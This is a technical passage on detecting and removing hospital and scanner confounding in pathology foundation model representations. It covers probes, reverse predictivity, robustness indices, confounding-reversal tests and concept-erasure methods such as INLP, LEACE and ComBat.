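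The angle also depends on the units. In the toy example with the original mix of 900 and 100, linear discriminant analysis gives the tumour probe a weight of about 0.88 on the stain axis and 22.2 on the cell axis, so the probe is only 2.3° from the cell axis. But switching hospitals still moves the score a fifth as far as switching tissues, because the hospitals are 10 apart on the stain axis and the tissues only 2 apart on the cell axis. Standardising both axes increases the angle to 11°.

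Weights can also mislead because a probe uses them to cancel unwanted variation. Suppose the data are balanced and tumour tissue takes up more stain, so that tumour patches sit 2 higher on both the stain axis and the cell axis. The best site probe then subtracts the cell reading from the stain reading to cancel the effect of the tumour. This puts a large weight on the cell axis, although the hospitals don't differ there. It therefore helps to also report the angle between the differences in class averages, which is 45° here and reflects the real overlap on the stain axis.

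Probing for one label while holding the other fixed avoids most of these problems. The team trains and tests a tumour probe on patches from hospital A only, then on patches from hospital B only. It does the same with a site probe on tumour patches only, then on normal patches only. Sharma and Tapadiva ran this kind of test on single types of blood cell. In the lopsided toy data, a tumour probe that uses only the stain is about 90% accurate on the pooled patches, but its balanced accuracy within each hospital is 50%, no better than chance.

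Pooled accuracy can also understate how well a probe detects tumour within each hospital. Suppose tumour raises the cell reading at hospital A and lowers it at hospital B, perhaps because the two scanners sharpen images differently. A tumour probe on the cell axis is then almost perfect within each hospital but at chance on the pooled data. Training the probe at one hospital and testing it at the other would reveal the reversal, since nearly every prediction would be wrong. If a probe works within both hospitals and transfers between them, that is good evidence that the representation has a disease direction common to both.

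### Why a linear probe can succeed so easily

In October 2026, Kutluozen and colleagues argued that accurate linear probes are weak evidence about how a representation is organised. They begin with random features, which Rahimi and Recht analysed in 2007. A random feature is a fixed function of the input with randomly drawn settings, such as a cosine wave with a random direction and frequency. A weighted average over infinitely many of these features can reproduce any sufficiently smooth attribute of the input. A finite sample of *d* features approximates that average in the way that an opinion poll approximates a population. The expected squared error is at most

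m K² R² / d

where *m* is the number of attributes, K limits the size of the features and R measures how intricate the attributes are. Doubling the number of features halves this limit. A wide enough network with random weights can therefore let a linear probe succeed even though it has learned nothing, which fits the high site scores of Rahbar's untrained networks.

A probe can thus reach high accuracy whether the attribute accounts for most of the variance in a representation or is only one of many things a probe could extract from it, with most of the variance unrelated to the attribute. Kutluozen and colleagues propose three measures to distinguish these cases.

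**Reverse predictivity** runs the regression in the other direction and predicts the representation from the attribute. If **x̂**ᵢ is the best linear prediction of representation **x**ᵢ from the attribute, and **μ** is the average representation, then

R²_rev = 1 − Σ ‖**x**ᵢ − **x̂**ᵢ‖² / Σ ‖**x**ᵢ − **μ**‖²

R²_rev is the share of the representation's variance that the attribute explains. For site, the best prediction of an image's representation is the average for its hospital, so R²_rev is the variance between hospital averages divided by the total variance. In the balanced toy example, R²_rev is 95.5% for site and 3.8% for tissue, although linear probes predict both almost perfectly. A probe can be perfect even when R²_rev is 1%, for example if one number in the representation equals the attribute exactly and 99 unrelated numbers each have the same variance.

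An attribute that takes few values can explain only so much of a large representation, so the measure needs a ceiling. Predictions from *r* independent numbers can vary in at most *r* directions, and no set of *r* directions holds more variance than the first *r* principal components. Therefore

R²_rev ≤ C_r = (λ₁ + … + λ_r) / (λ₁ + … + λ_d)

*r* is 1 for two hospitals and 4 for five. In the toy example the ceiling is 95.8%, so site reaches almost all of it and tissue reaches 4%. Dividing by the ceiling makes models with different spectra easier to compare.

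**Spectral concentration** measures how closely the leading components follow the attribute, regardless of how much variance they hold. To calculate it, the researchers keep the first *r* components, rescale them to equal variance and recompute R²_rev. A value near 1 means the leading directions are almost entirely linear functions of the attribute.

In a **transfer** test, researchers train a probe under one condition and test it under another, as in the check between hospitals. If the probe relied on a pattern specific to the first condition, it should fail in the second.

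### The same probe accuracy with different geometry

Kutluozen and colleagues first tried the measures in a simulation where they knew the right answer. They drew points at random from a square, passed the two coordinates through 256 fixed cosine waves and fed the results to small nonlinear networks. They left some networks with random weights and trained others to output the two coordinates, with or without weight decay (a penalty on large weights).

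At a width of 1,024, linear probes recovered the coordinates almost perfectly from all three kinds of network. Reverse predictivity was 0.99 for the networks trained with weight decay, 0.78 for those trained without it and about 0.2 for the random networks. The top two components held 99.6% of the variance in the networks trained with weight decay and 25% in the random networks. The proposed explanation is that reading a coordinate from a low-variance direction takes a large weight, so a penalty on weights pushes the coordinates into the leading directions.

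Spectral concentration was less reliable here because it rose with width in random networks, from 0.16 at 4 units to 0.71 at 1,024. A high value is therefore not enough by itself to establish that training organised a representation around the attribute. The researchers present all three measures as ways to rule out such organisation when scores are low.

The next test used DINOv3, which was pretrained without labels, and 20,000 cartoon scenes. Each scene contained four people and two animals, and the same layouts appeared in two visual styles, underwater and Western. The attributes were the 12 coordinates of the figures' positions. The baseline was an untrained copy of the network.

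| Measure | Pretrained | Untrained |
|---|---|---|
| Variation in position that a linear probe explains | 0.88 | 0.33 |
| Reverse predictivity | 0.18 | 0.02 |
| Reverse predictivity as a share of its ceiling (underwater scenes) | 0.35 | 0.05 |
| Correlation of probe predictions with true position, same style | 0.91 | 0.51 |
| The same correlation after a change of style | 0.65 | 0.23 |

The untrained network's probe score depends partly on how the probe is tuned. A better-chosen penalty raised it from 0.33 to 0.66, which reduced the pretrained network's advantage to a factor of about 1.4. The advantage on reverse predictivity was about tenfold, so pretraining had changed the organisation of the representation much more than the probe scores suggest. The pretrained network also had 90% of its position-related variance in 17 components, while untrained copies needed 55 to 59.

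The correlation makes the transfer result look better than it is, because it ignores errors in the scale and offset of the predictions. Kutluozen and colleagues also centred each style's vectors separately. When they rescaled the predictions using half of the images in the new style, the pretrained network's probes explained only 16% or 31% of the variation in position, depending on which style the probes were trained on.

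On two other sets of artificial images, the pretrained network had higher probe accuracy than the untrained one but lower reverse predictivity. Probes explained 42% of the variation in one set's attributes with the pretrained network and 16% with the untrained one, compared with 85% and 61% for the other set. Nearly all the variance in the untrained networks lay in a handful of directions, which put their ceiling close to 1. Results also depended on how the researchers coded the attributes, which changed the sign of the comparison for two of six model-dataset pairs.

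On photographs of faces, pretrained networks reached 28–36% of the ceiling and untrained ones 7–11%. No pretrained network got much beyond half the ceiling in any test. This is unsurprising, because a general-purpose model has to represent far more than a dozen attributes chosen afterwards. The measure also gives low scores to attributes that a network encodes in rare, low-variance or strongly curved patterns, so a low score doesn't mean that the network doesn't encode the attribute.

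None of these experiments used medical images, but the calculation is easy to add to a truncation test. On balanced data, the team computes R²_rev for site and for tissue and compares the two values. The comparison shows whether site or tissue dominates, a question that retained accuracy leaves open.

### The robustness index

Pathology researchers usually compare the two signals through distances instead. The robustness index asks whether a patch's nearest neighbours in the representation tend to share its biological class or its medical centre. De Jong and colleagues introduced it in January 2025 as a ratio over the 50 nearest neighbours of every patch:

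R = (neighbours of the same class) / (neighbours from the same centre)

A value above 1 means that class shapes the neighbourhoods more than centre does. Of the ten models tested, only Virchow2 scored above 1, at 1.2. UNI scored 0.88, Phikon 0.84 and Phikon-v2 0.74. Neighbours that match on both class and centre count in both the numerator and the denominator, which pulls the ratio towards 1.

In PathoROB, Kömen and colleagues count only the neighbours that separate the two explanations:

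RI = SO / (SO + OS)

SO is the number of neighbours of the same class from another centre, and OS is the number of another class from the same centre. This version runs from 0 (centre dominates) to 1 (class dominates), so its values can't be compared with the earlier ones. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025), a prostate cancer benchmark, reports that PathoROB's 20 models scored between 0.463 and 0.877 in 2025.

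*Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* (Filiot, Thaeter and colleagues, 2026) includes an extended leaderboard from July 2026, with scores from 0.446 to 0.928. Virchow2 scores 0.861 and Phikon-v2 0.469. The top model is Atlas 2. BIFOLD reports that the company Aignostics released it in January 2026 with robustness as an explicit aim. Aignostics researchers also helped to build the benchmark. Each score is an average over three datasets, and a model's results can differ widely between them. Phikon-v2, for example, scores 0.768 on the oesophagus patches but 0.019 on Camelyon.

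The toy example shows that linear probes can work well whether the index is low or high. A tumour patch from hospital A is 2 away from the centre of A's normal patches and 10 away from the centre of B's tumour patches. Its nearest informative neighbours are therefore normal patches from its own hospital, and the index is close to 0. If the stain difference were 2 and the cell difference were 10, the index would be close to 1, but both probes are almost perfect in either case.

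Real models show something similar. The table gives results from Grisi and colleagues for five pathology models on Camelyon. The balanced accuracies come from nearest-neighbour classifiers.

| Model | Tumour accuracy | Centre accuracy | Robustness index |
|---|---|---|---|
| GenBio-PathFM | 98.3% | 92.7% | 0.842 |
| H-optimus-1 | 98.6% | 97.8% | 0.664 |
| UNI2-h | 98.6% | 98.6% | 0.515 |
| UNI | 98.2% | 99.9% | 0.108 |
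| Hibou-L | 97.1% | 100.0% | 0.013 |

H-optimus-1 and UNI differ by only 0.4 points in tumour accuracy and 2.1 points in centre accuracy, but the index is six times as high for H-optimus-1. Small differences in centre accuracy are still informative, because ranking all 20 models by centre accuracy nearly reverses their ranking by index (rank correlation −0.95). When accuracy is near its ceiling, real differences between models change it only slightly, which is also why it can hide separation lost after truncation. These accuracies come from nearest-neighbour classifiers, which use the same distances as the index, so the accuracy of linear probes might track the index less closely.

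Grisi and colleagues also found a flaw in how the index's number of neighbours is set. PathoROB uses the number that best predicts the biological class, which was 11 on Camelyon. Most of those 11 neighbours share both the patch's class and its centre, so they don't count towards the index. The first neighbour that does count typically appeared at about rank 149. As a result, only 10–46% of patches contributed to a model's score, and different models' scores were based on different patches.

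Their alternative gives every patch a score. It finds the five nearest neighbours of each informative kind and compares the average distances:

margin = (d_OS − d_SO) / (d_OS + d_SO)

A positive margin means that patches of the same class from another centre are closer than patches of another class from the same centre. The median margin on Camelyon ranged from 0.20 for Virchow2 to −0.44 for Hibou-L. Even for Virchow2, 12.9% of patches had a margin of zero or below, compared with 99.3% for Hibou-L. Ranking models by median margin agreed closely with ranking them by the index (0.95), so the margin is mainly useful for finding the vulnerable patches within a model that looks robust on average.

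### Fine-tuning that rearranges the representation

A network's geometry can change drastically while its accuracy on medical tasks barely changes. Filiot and colleagues fine-tuned ten pathology models to make them less sensitive to scanner and stain. The clearest before-and-after comparison is for Phikon-v2, on lymph node patches from five Dutch centres whose data were not used in the fine-tuning.

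The researchers clustered the patches by their full representations, without using labels. They then measured how well the clusters matched centre and tumour status using the adjusted Rand index, which is 1 for identical groupings and about 0 for chance agreement. After fine-tuning, the index fell from 0.46 to 0.01 for centre and rose from 0.00 to 0.67 for tumour status. In a plot of the first two principal components, the three centres that used the same scanner model originally formed a single cloud, and the two with other scanners each formed their own. After fine-tuning, the centres mixed and tumour separated from normal tissue.

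Over the same fine-tuning, Phikon-v2's average linear-probe score on THUNDER, a collection of medical classification tasks, rose from 79.3 to 80.7. Across all ten models, this score changed by between −1.1 and +1.4 points, and four models got slightly worse. Their robustness indices rose by 0.03 to 0.34. The clustering and the linear probes used different datasets, so this doesn't compare the two on the same patches. But the results fit the simulation, in which probe accuracy stayed the same while the share of variance changed.

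After fine-tuning, Filiot and colleagues measured robustness with the index, the clusters and a retrieval test, in which the network had to find the same piece of tissue in scans from other machines. All three measures depend on distances, and a site signal can be too small to affect distances much but still be easy for a probe to detect. Filiot and colleagues didn't train a probe to predict the centre afterwards, so their results don't show whether fine-tuning removed the site signal.

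If fine-tuning shrank the stain difference in the toy example from 10 to 1.2 and left the cell difference at 2, splitting the patches into two clusters would separate tumour from normal tissue rather than one hospital from the other. But with a scatter of 0.3, the hospitals would still be four standard deviations apart, so a linear site probe would be 97.7% accurate. Similarly, in the table of real models, GenBio-PathFM has a high index, yet a classifier identifies the centre correctly for nearly 93% of its patches.

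The effect of the fine-tuning is also hard to determine because the paper doesn't describe the training method. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) points this out and offers a documented alternative called SPECTRA. SPECTRA uses a public set of tissue sections that a laboratory stained in 13 ways and scanned on seven machines. For each patch, training pulls together its vectors under two of these conditions and pushes away the vectors of other locations under the second condition. Because every candidate shares that second condition, the network can't find the match by recognising the scanner or stain.

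SPECTRA raised Phikon-v2's robustness index from 0.470 to 0.836. The team used the index to decide when to stop training, so this gain is somewhat optimistic. Across seven models, linear-probe scores on THUNDER changed by between −0.4 and +1.7 points. On a set of cancer types from TCGA, however, scores fell in 20 of 21 combinations of model and classifier, by 5 points on average. The experiments don't show whether the original models were using hospital differences to recognise cancer types, in which case the drop is an improvement, or whether fine-tuning erased useful biological information.

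In *Low-Rank Adaptations for increased Generalization in Foundation Model features*, Bøe, Kleppe and colleagues (2026) took a related approach, using heavily altered images to train a small add-on to a pathology model. They report fewer signs of dataset-specific information, which is a more cautious claim than saying the information is gone.

Running the truncation test before and after fine-tuning would help show whether fine-tuning removed the site signal or only moved it. If, after fine-tuning, the site probe failed on the leading components but still succeeded on the full representation, fine-tuning would have moved the signal into lower-variance directions, where a classifier could still detect it. If the site probe failed on both, and a small nonlinear probe failed too, there would be much better reason to think the signal was gone.

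## Testing whether a classifier relies on site

Retention describes what a new classifier could read from a representation, whereas reliance is a property of the diagnostic classifier itself.

### Why a successful probe can't settle the question

A site probe learns its weights from site labels. The diagnostic classifier learns different weights from medical labels, and those may give the site direction almost no influence. If the probe uses activations from a middle layer, later layers may also discard the site information.

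Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, demonstrated this with networks that judge whether one sentence follows from another. They built a training set in which every main verb was in the past tense, so tense could not help with the task. After training, they probed the networks' sentence vectors for tense, using new sentences in both tenses. For one network, the probe was 82.8% accurate, compared with 82.9% when the same network was trained on an equally large set with mixed tenses. Chance accuracy was 50%.

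Much of this information came from the word vectors the networks started with. When the researchers used random starting vectors instead, accuracy fell to about 63%, but it was still nearly the same whether or not tense had varied in training. In an artificial version of the task, a network had to check whether two strings began with the same letter. The researchers inserted the letter *c* into a random half of the strings, and a probe could detect its presence well above chance even though it was irrelevant to the task.

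The probes were small neural networks, but the argument applies equally to linear ones. In the running case, a team could train a tumour classifier on patches from hospital A alone. Information about the hospital could not have helped the classifier during training, but a probe on its representation might identify the hospital almost perfectly. Ravichander and colleagues point out that a failed probe is more informative than a successful one, because a classifier is unlikely to rely on information that a suitable probe can't find.

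### Reversing the link between site and disease

The most direct test is to train the diagnostic classifier on data in which site and disease go together, then test it on data in which they don't. In 2024, Kömen and colleagues did this with the two CAMELYON16 hospitals, training linear tumour classifiers on four mixes of 30,000 patches. Tumour made up 50%, 67%, 83% or 100% of the patches from Radboud and 50%, 33%, 17% or 0% of those from Utrecht, which gives a Cramér's V of 0, 0.33, 0.67 or 1. They tested every classifier on the same 5,000 normal patches from Radboud and 5,000 tumour patches from Utrecht. This is the opposite pattern, so a classifier that had learned only to label Radboud patches as tumour and Utrecht patches as normal would get every one wrong.

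Accuracy was above 90% with the balanced mix and clearly lower with the 83% mix. With complete confounding it was below chance, at less than 20% for some models and just under 50% for others. The classifiers used the same frozen vectors each time, so the training mix alone shifted them from detecting tumours well towards detecting the hospital. Stain normalisation helped most with the two most lopsided mixes, but the fully confounded classifiers still did worse than guessing.

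UNI and Virchow were slightly more robust than older models such as Ciga, particularly on the two intermediate mixes, even though their site signals were stronger. Ranking these models by a site probe alone would have put them in the wrong order. The newer models may also represent tumour more clearly, which would leave the classifier with less to gain from using information about the hospital, but the experiment didn't test this.

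The differences between models warrant some caution because the whole test set came from four slides, with 2,500 patches from each. The five repetitions also reused the same splits, so their spread measures variation in training but not how the results would change with other patients.

PathoROB turned this experiment into a standard test. It raises V in steps, keeps the size of the training set and the totals for each class and hospital fixed, and scores the classifier on balanced data. If a(V) is the balanced accuracy after training at a given V, and V₁ to V_S are the steps above zero, the average performance drop is

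APD = (1/S) Σ ( a(Vₛ)/a(0) − 1 )

BIFOLD reports robustness deficits in all 20 models. One classifier confidently labelled a clearly malignant patch as normal because the patch came from a hospital that the classifier associated with healthy tissue. Kömen and colleagues found that choosing a more robust model considerably reduced such errors but did not eliminate them.

Grisi and colleagues repeated the test on their own 20 models. To correct for chance, they replaced APD with the area under the loss of above-chance accuracy:

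nIPD = ∫₀¹ ( a(V) − a(0) ) / ( a(0) − chance ) dV

In a two-class task, a classifier whose accuracy falls linearly from 95% at V = 0 to 50% at V = 1 has an nIPD of −50%.

The tests also covered four models that produce one vector for a whole slide, with prostate biopsies from two hospitals for training and biopsies from a third source for further testing.

| Model | nIPD, training hospitals | nIPD, new source |
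|---|---|---|
| MOOZY | −6.5% | +4.8% |
| PRISM | −7.8% | −8.3% |
| TITAN | −18.9% | −12.6% |
| Prov-GigaPath | −24.5% | −10.7% |

The hospital could be predicted almost perfectly from all four models, yet Prov-GigaPath's performance dropped nearly four times as much as MOOZY's. MOOZY's pretraining data included the public collection that supplied these biopsies, which may have helped it. The last column is harder to interpret because it mixes reliance on the hospital with the difficulty of working on unfamiliar slides. Prov-GigaPath's balanced accuracy on the new source was only 54.8% before any confounding, which left little room for a further drop, and its APD there was just 1.2%.

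A team that can't retrain the classifier can still examine its errors. De Jong and colleagues traced mistakes in classifying cancer type to images of other cancer types from the same medical centre, as one would expect if similarity of site had shifted the predictions towards the wrong class.

Both approaches need to know where each image came from. *When Are Multimodal Predictions Biologically Supported?* (Steiner, Arango-Argoty and colleagues, 2026) proposes a check for when the confounder is unknown. The check tests whether a prediction stays stable as the make-up of the patient group changes. In simulations where a confounder strongly determined the outcome, it flagged the problem in 23–83% of cases, depending on the type of model. On real data from TCGA, the confounding it detected came from cancer type, so whether it can detect hospital shortcuts remains uncertain.

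### Comparing the classifiers' weights

Reversing the association requires enough examples of every combination of site and disease. *Weight Space Correlation Analysis* (2025) instead looks for reliance in the trained weights. The method freezes a network trained for a medical task and trains a second output layer to predict the scanner. It then projects the weights of both output layers onto the principal components that hold 99% of the variance, keeping at least 50, and measures the cosine of the angle between them.

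In experiments on fetal ultrasound, a network trained to recognise four standard views, such as the head or the femur, was 95.8% accurate. Probes on its frozen representation identified the scanner with an AUROC of 0.914, but the weights for views and scanners had cosine similarities close to 0.

The researchers then induced a shortcut by discarding images until most of those for each view came from a single scanner, giving a V of about 0.53. The cosines rose, and rose further in a network trained to predict views and scanners together. They stayed near 0 with a balanced dataset. Accuracy was similar in all the datasets, so it would not have revealed the change.

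In a network that predicts premature birth from images of the cervix, the medical classifier's weights aligned moderately with those for cervical length, an established risk factor, and only weakly with those for the scanner. They also aligned moderately with those for pixel spacing, an acquisition property, although this network receives pixel spacing as an input. The strongest alignment involved birth weight, but the paper rightly dismisses it. The birth-weight probe had an AUROC of only 0.61, and the weights of a probe that weak don't identify a meaningful direction.

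The paper calls a high cosine a reliable indicator of shortcut learning, but its evidence doesn't fully support that claim. It did not test the biased classifier on images with the scanner pattern reversed, so the rise in the cosines is the main evidence that the classifier had adopted a shortcut. The paper acknowledges that a high cosine can't show whether the network uses the scanner to predict the view or the view to predict the scanner. The reference distribution for unrelated tasks also seems to come from separately trained networks. The internal coordinates of such networks don't correspond, so the weights would be nearly perpendicular even if the tasks had a lot in common.

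A low cosine can be misleading too. Projecting onto the leading components removes any shortcut that lies in a low-variance direction. The angle also doesn't measure how far apart the hospitals' representations are, so a change of hospital can shift the tumour score even when the weight vectors are nearly perpendicular.

For a linear classifier, it is better to calculate that shift directly:

r = | **w** · (**m**_A − **m**_B) | / | **w** · (**m**_tumour − **m**_normal) |

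Here **w** is the diagnostic classifier's weight vector and each **m** is an average representation, with hospitals compared within the same tissue and tissues within the same hospital. In the toy example, linear discriminant analysis gives r = 0 with balanced training data, 0.2 with the original mix and 25 with complete confounding, although the representation is the same in all three cases. The ratio still includes any real difference between the hospitals' patients in the site signal. It also describes an average patch, so the classifier's output for a few patches may depend on the hospital much more.

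### Changing how strongly a network encodes site

A third test is to vary how strongly the network encodes site and check whether its medical predictions change. Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2023) developed this approach in *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing*, studying age rather than site in chest X-rays and skin images. They trained a network to predict both disease and age, and made it encode age more or less strongly by scaling the gradient from the age output, reversing its sign in some runs. They then compared how well each version encoded age with how unequally it performed across age groups. If unfairness rises and falls with the encoding of age, the network is probably using age as a shortcut; otherwise, the unfairness probably has another cause.

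This comparison is especially useful for attributes such as age, which can affect disease risk, so a classifier can legitimately use them. To adapt it to site, a team would train several versions of the network with a site output and plot each version's site-probe score against its loss of accuracy on reversed data.

In two experiments, the amount of irrelevant information in the networks changed without a visible effect on the main task. Training the ultrasound network to predict scanners alongside views raised the scanner AUROC from 0.914 to 0.997, but accuracy on the views barely changed, from 95.8% to 95.7%, and the cosines stayed low. In Ravichander and colleagues' letter task, smaller networks encoded less of the irrelevant letter but did the main task equally well. Neither experiment tested the networks on reversed data.

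The test requires altering the network, which limits its use for frozen foundation models. A team would have to fine-tune the model or insert a trainable layer after it, and the results would apply to the altered system. Changing the site signal can also damage or strengthen the disease signal, so the team should track both.

### Availability as a cause of reliance

A classifier may rely on site simply because site helps it predict the training labels. Suppose the tissue in a patch favours tumour by 3 to 1, but the patch comes from a hospital where normal patches outnumber tumour patches 5 to 1 in the training data. If the two classes are equally common overall, the combined odds are 3 to 5 and the best guess is normal. This calculation is correct for the training hospitals and produces the same kind of error as BIFOLD's malignant patch. A drop in accuracy at intermediate values of V therefore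 doesn't show that the classifier had a preference for easy features.

Hermann and colleagues separated the two causes by comparing networks with the statistically optimal classifier, which weighs each feature only by how well it predicts the label. If one feature is right 90% of the time and another 95%, the optimal classifier follows the second when they disagree, and it will be right in about 68% of those cases if the two features' errors are independent. By this standard, the deep networks were biased toward scaled-up features. The researchers found the same bias in image tasks, and their mathematical analysis also predicted it.

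*Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) extends the idea to realistic datasets, where nobody can set availability by hand. It measures availability through the neural tangent kernel, which describes how much a training step on one example changes the network's output on another. The network quickly learns features that align with the kernel's leading directions.

For a linear classifier on frozen, centred representations, the kernel is the dot product of each pair of vectors, and its leading directions are the leading principal components. A balanced two-class label aligns with the kernel in proportion to the squared distance between the class averages. In the toy example, these averages are 10 apart for the hospitals and 2 apart for the tissues, so site is 25 times as available as tissue.

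The 20-model experiment provides the best evidence that site's prominence in real medical models matters. Classifiers tended to lose less accuracy when they used models with higher median margins, in which site dominated the distances between vectors less. Grisi and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.88 on Camelyon and 0.93 on both other datasets for the training hospitals, and between 0.64 and 0.85 for new hospitals. Measures of a representation can therefore help people choose between foundation models. But the models also differ in size, training data and quality of disease signal, so the correlation doesn't show that reducing site's prominence in a given model would reduce reliance by the same amount. Among the four slide-level models, for example, only PRISM had a positive margin, yet MOOZY lost slightly less accuracy.

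### When two models have equal retention but differ in reliance

Suppose two models have the same retention for site and the same retention for disease, but a classifier built on one relies on site much more than a classifier built on the other. Retention can't explain this difference, because it is the same in both models.

A worked case shows how large such a difference can be. In models P and Q, the site and disease signals lie on separate directions, and both directions survive truncation, so retention is 100% for each signal in each model. A team trains linear discriminant analysis under complete confounding and tests it on reversed data. If D_site and D_disease are the values of the separation D for the two signals, then

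accuracy on reversed data = Φ( (D_disease² − D_site²) / (2 √(D_disease² + D_site²)) )

| | Model P | Model Q |
|---|---|---|
| D_site, D_disease | 5, 6 | 7, 6 |
| Site probe accuracy | 99.4% | 99.98% |
| Disease probe accuracy | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| Retention, site and disease | 100%, 100% | 100%, 100% |
| Accuracy on reversed data | 76% | 24% |

The two models look nearly the same in the probe results, but one classifier relies mostly on tissue and the other mostly on hospital. The cause here is the margin of the site probe, since differences in margin barely show in accuracy when it is near its maximum. Margin is one of several possible explanations for such a result, and each has its own test.

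| Possible difference | Test |
|---|---|
| Margins | Measure D or log-loss for both probes and check whether the values predict the scores on reversed data |
| Output weights | Calculate r for each diagnostic classifier |
| Training order | Save the classifier at intervals, score every version on reversed data, then train both to convergence |
| Nonlinear use | Train a linear and a nonlinear classifier on the same vectors and the same mix, and compare their losses |

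Output weights can differ even when the margins match. For example, two teams could download the same foundation model, choose different penalties or mixes of hospitals, and build classifiers with very different values of r.

When training stops early, a classifier's reliance on site can depend on which components it learns first. If a least-squares classifier starts with zero weights, gradient descent has learned a fraction 1 − e^(−λⱼt) of the final weight on component *j* by time *t*, where λⱼ is the component's variance. When it has learned 95% of the weight on a component with a variance of 25, it has learned only 11% on one with a variance of 1. If site has the larger variance, the classifier will rely on it most at the start. A difference in reliance that disappears with longer training was probably due to stopping early.

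Nonlinear use is a plausible explanation when the classifier has layers of its own, as most whole-slide classifiers do. Carretero and colleagues compared two such classifiers on identical frozen patch vectors from six pathology models. ABMIL takes a weighted average of the patches, while TransMIL first uses transformer layers to update each patch's vector based on the others. They trained both classifiers at five levels of confounding, from V = 0 to V = 1, with ten random training sets per fold, and tested them on slides in which hospital and diagnosis were unrelated. Their summary score is the area under the curve of balanced accuracy against V, so 100 means perfect accuracy at every level of confounding.

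Averaged over four datasets, ABMIL scored higher than TransMIL for five of the six models, and its average lead across all six was 1.2 points. Some gaps on individual datasets were much wider. With vectors from the model CONCH, ABMIL scored 79.1 on CAMELYON16 and TransMIL scored 66.2. With vectors from KEEP, TransMIL scored higher on a set of skin tumours, 87.6 to ABMIL's 82.0. Both classifiers use the same patch vectors, so truncating the vectors would give the same retention for both, and retention could not have predicted any of these gaps.

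The gaps may not all reflect reliance on site, since a classifier that is better at the task also scores higher. KEEP's vectors were among the least dominated by hospital, but with ABMIL they scored only 54.8 on CAMELYON16, which could mean the classifier was poor at finding small tumours in whole slides. ABMIL also trained at ten times TransMIL's learning rate for the same number of passes through the data, so training order could explain part of the difference. Separating these causes would require each classifier's accuracy at V = 0 and a comparison after both had finished learning.

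## Removing the site signal and measuring what changes

If a classifier relies on site, deleting the site signal from the representation should change its predictions. *Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) applied this reasoning to the language model BERT by removing properties such as part of speech from its internal vectors and measuring how much worse it became at predicting words. A probe's accuracy for a property was not correlated with how much removing that property worsened BERT's predictions.

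In the hospital example, the team removes the site signal, keeps as much of the other information as it can, and compares disease accuracy before and after. Accuracy at a hospital that supplied no training data is the most informative. If the classifier was using site as a shortcut, removing the signal should lower its accuracy on data with the same imbalance as the training set and raise it at a new hospital where the shortcut fails.

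The team also has to decide whether to retrain the classifier afterwards. Keeping its weights fixed tests the existing classifier, while retraining tests how a new one would use the remaining information, and the results can differ. In *LEACE*, Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) erased gender from BERT's vectors for short biographies and predicted each person's profession. Accuracy fell from 79.3% to 77.3%, and the typical gap between men and women in the rate of correct predictions fell from 0.198 to 0.084. Refitting the classifier on the erased vectors raised accuracy to 78.1% but widened the gap to 0.158.

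### Why not drop the leading components?

One way to remove the site signal, based on the truncation test, is to discard the leading components. This works in the toy example, where the first component is the stain axis. In the example with 1,000 components, however, it also removes most of a disease signal that lies mainly in the leading 100.

Dropping components can also leave a lot of site information behind, since Kömen and colleagues found it in many components of pathology models, including low-variance ones. The methods below instead use site labels to choose what to remove.

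### Iterative null-space projection

Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, introduced iterative null-space projection (INLP). The team trains a linear site probe with weights **w**, then removes each representation's component along **w**:

**x** ← **x** − **w** (**w** · **x**) / (**w** · **w**)

The probe now gives every image the same score. A new probe may still identify the site from other directions, so the team trains one on the projected vectors and removes its direction too. They repeat this until a new probe does no better than guessing. With two hospitals, each round removes one direction.

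INLP's weakness is that a probe's weights can include directions that have nothing to do with site. In the earlier balanced variant of the toy example, where tumour patches are 2 higher on both axes, the best site probe subtracts the cell reading from the stain reading. Removing that direction leaves only a diagonal, along which the hospitals are 6.8 apart with a scatter of 0.3, so a second probe still identifies them almost perfectly. The second round removes the diagonal too, along with everything the representation contained about tumour.

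*Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (Kumar, Tan and Sharma, 2022) shows mathematically how a probe can draw on features of the main task. Belrose and colleagues cite it as evidence that INLP needlessly damages useful parts of a representation.

### Closed-form erasure

LEACE (least-squares concept erasure) removes the difference between the hospitals' averages instead of the probe's weights. For two hospitals, let **δ** be that difference, **μ** the overall average and **C** the covariance matrix. The general formula then reduces to

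r(**x**) = **x** − **δ** · [ **δ**ᵀ**C**⁻¹(**x** − **μ**) / **δ**ᵀ**C**⁻¹**δ** ]

The term in square brackets estimates how far the image lies towards hospital A, as a fraction of the gap between the hospitals. The formula subtracts that fraction of the gap, so images from both hospitals end up with the same average, **μ**. In the toy variant, LEACE removes the stain difference and keeps the cell reading. A site probe then performs at chance, while a tumour probe remains almost perfect.

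Belrose and colleagues proved that no linear probe can improve on a constant output exactly when the average vector is the same at every hospital. If these averages are equal, every linear score also has the same average at each hospital. For a convex loss such as log-loss, a probe's average loss can't be lower than the loss from always outputting that average score. They also proved that LEACE makes the averages equal with the smallest mean squared change to the vectors of any linear map with an added constant. For K hospitals, LEACE removes at most K − 1 directions.

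Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022) support the same idea with a simpler method in *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush*. A single projection along the difference between the gender groups' average word vectors hid gender about as well as 35 rounds of INLP and changed the words' nearest neighbours less.

Even LEACE removes some disease information if the site and disease signals overlap. Erasing site multiplies the disease signal's S by sin²θ, where θ is the angle between the site and disease differences after whitening. If S = 2.0 and the signals are perpendicular, the best disease accuracy stays at 84.1%. At 45°, S falls to 1.0, so D² falls from 4 to 1.0 / (1 − 1.0/4) = 1.33 and the best accuracy falls to Φ(0.58), or 72%.

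### ComBat

ComBat comes from gene-expression research and is widely used in brain imaging. It adjusts each number in the representation separately. For number *j* of image *i* from site *s*,

x*ᵢⱼ = (xᵢⱼ − fᵢⱼ − γₛⱼ) / σₛⱼ + fᵢⱼ

Here fᵢⱼ is the value a regression predicts from attributes worth keeping, such as age and diagnosis; γₛⱼ is the site's shift; and σₛⱼ is its relative spread. ComBat also pulls each site's estimates of γₛⱼ and σₛⱼ towards their averages over j, which makes them more stable when a site has few images.

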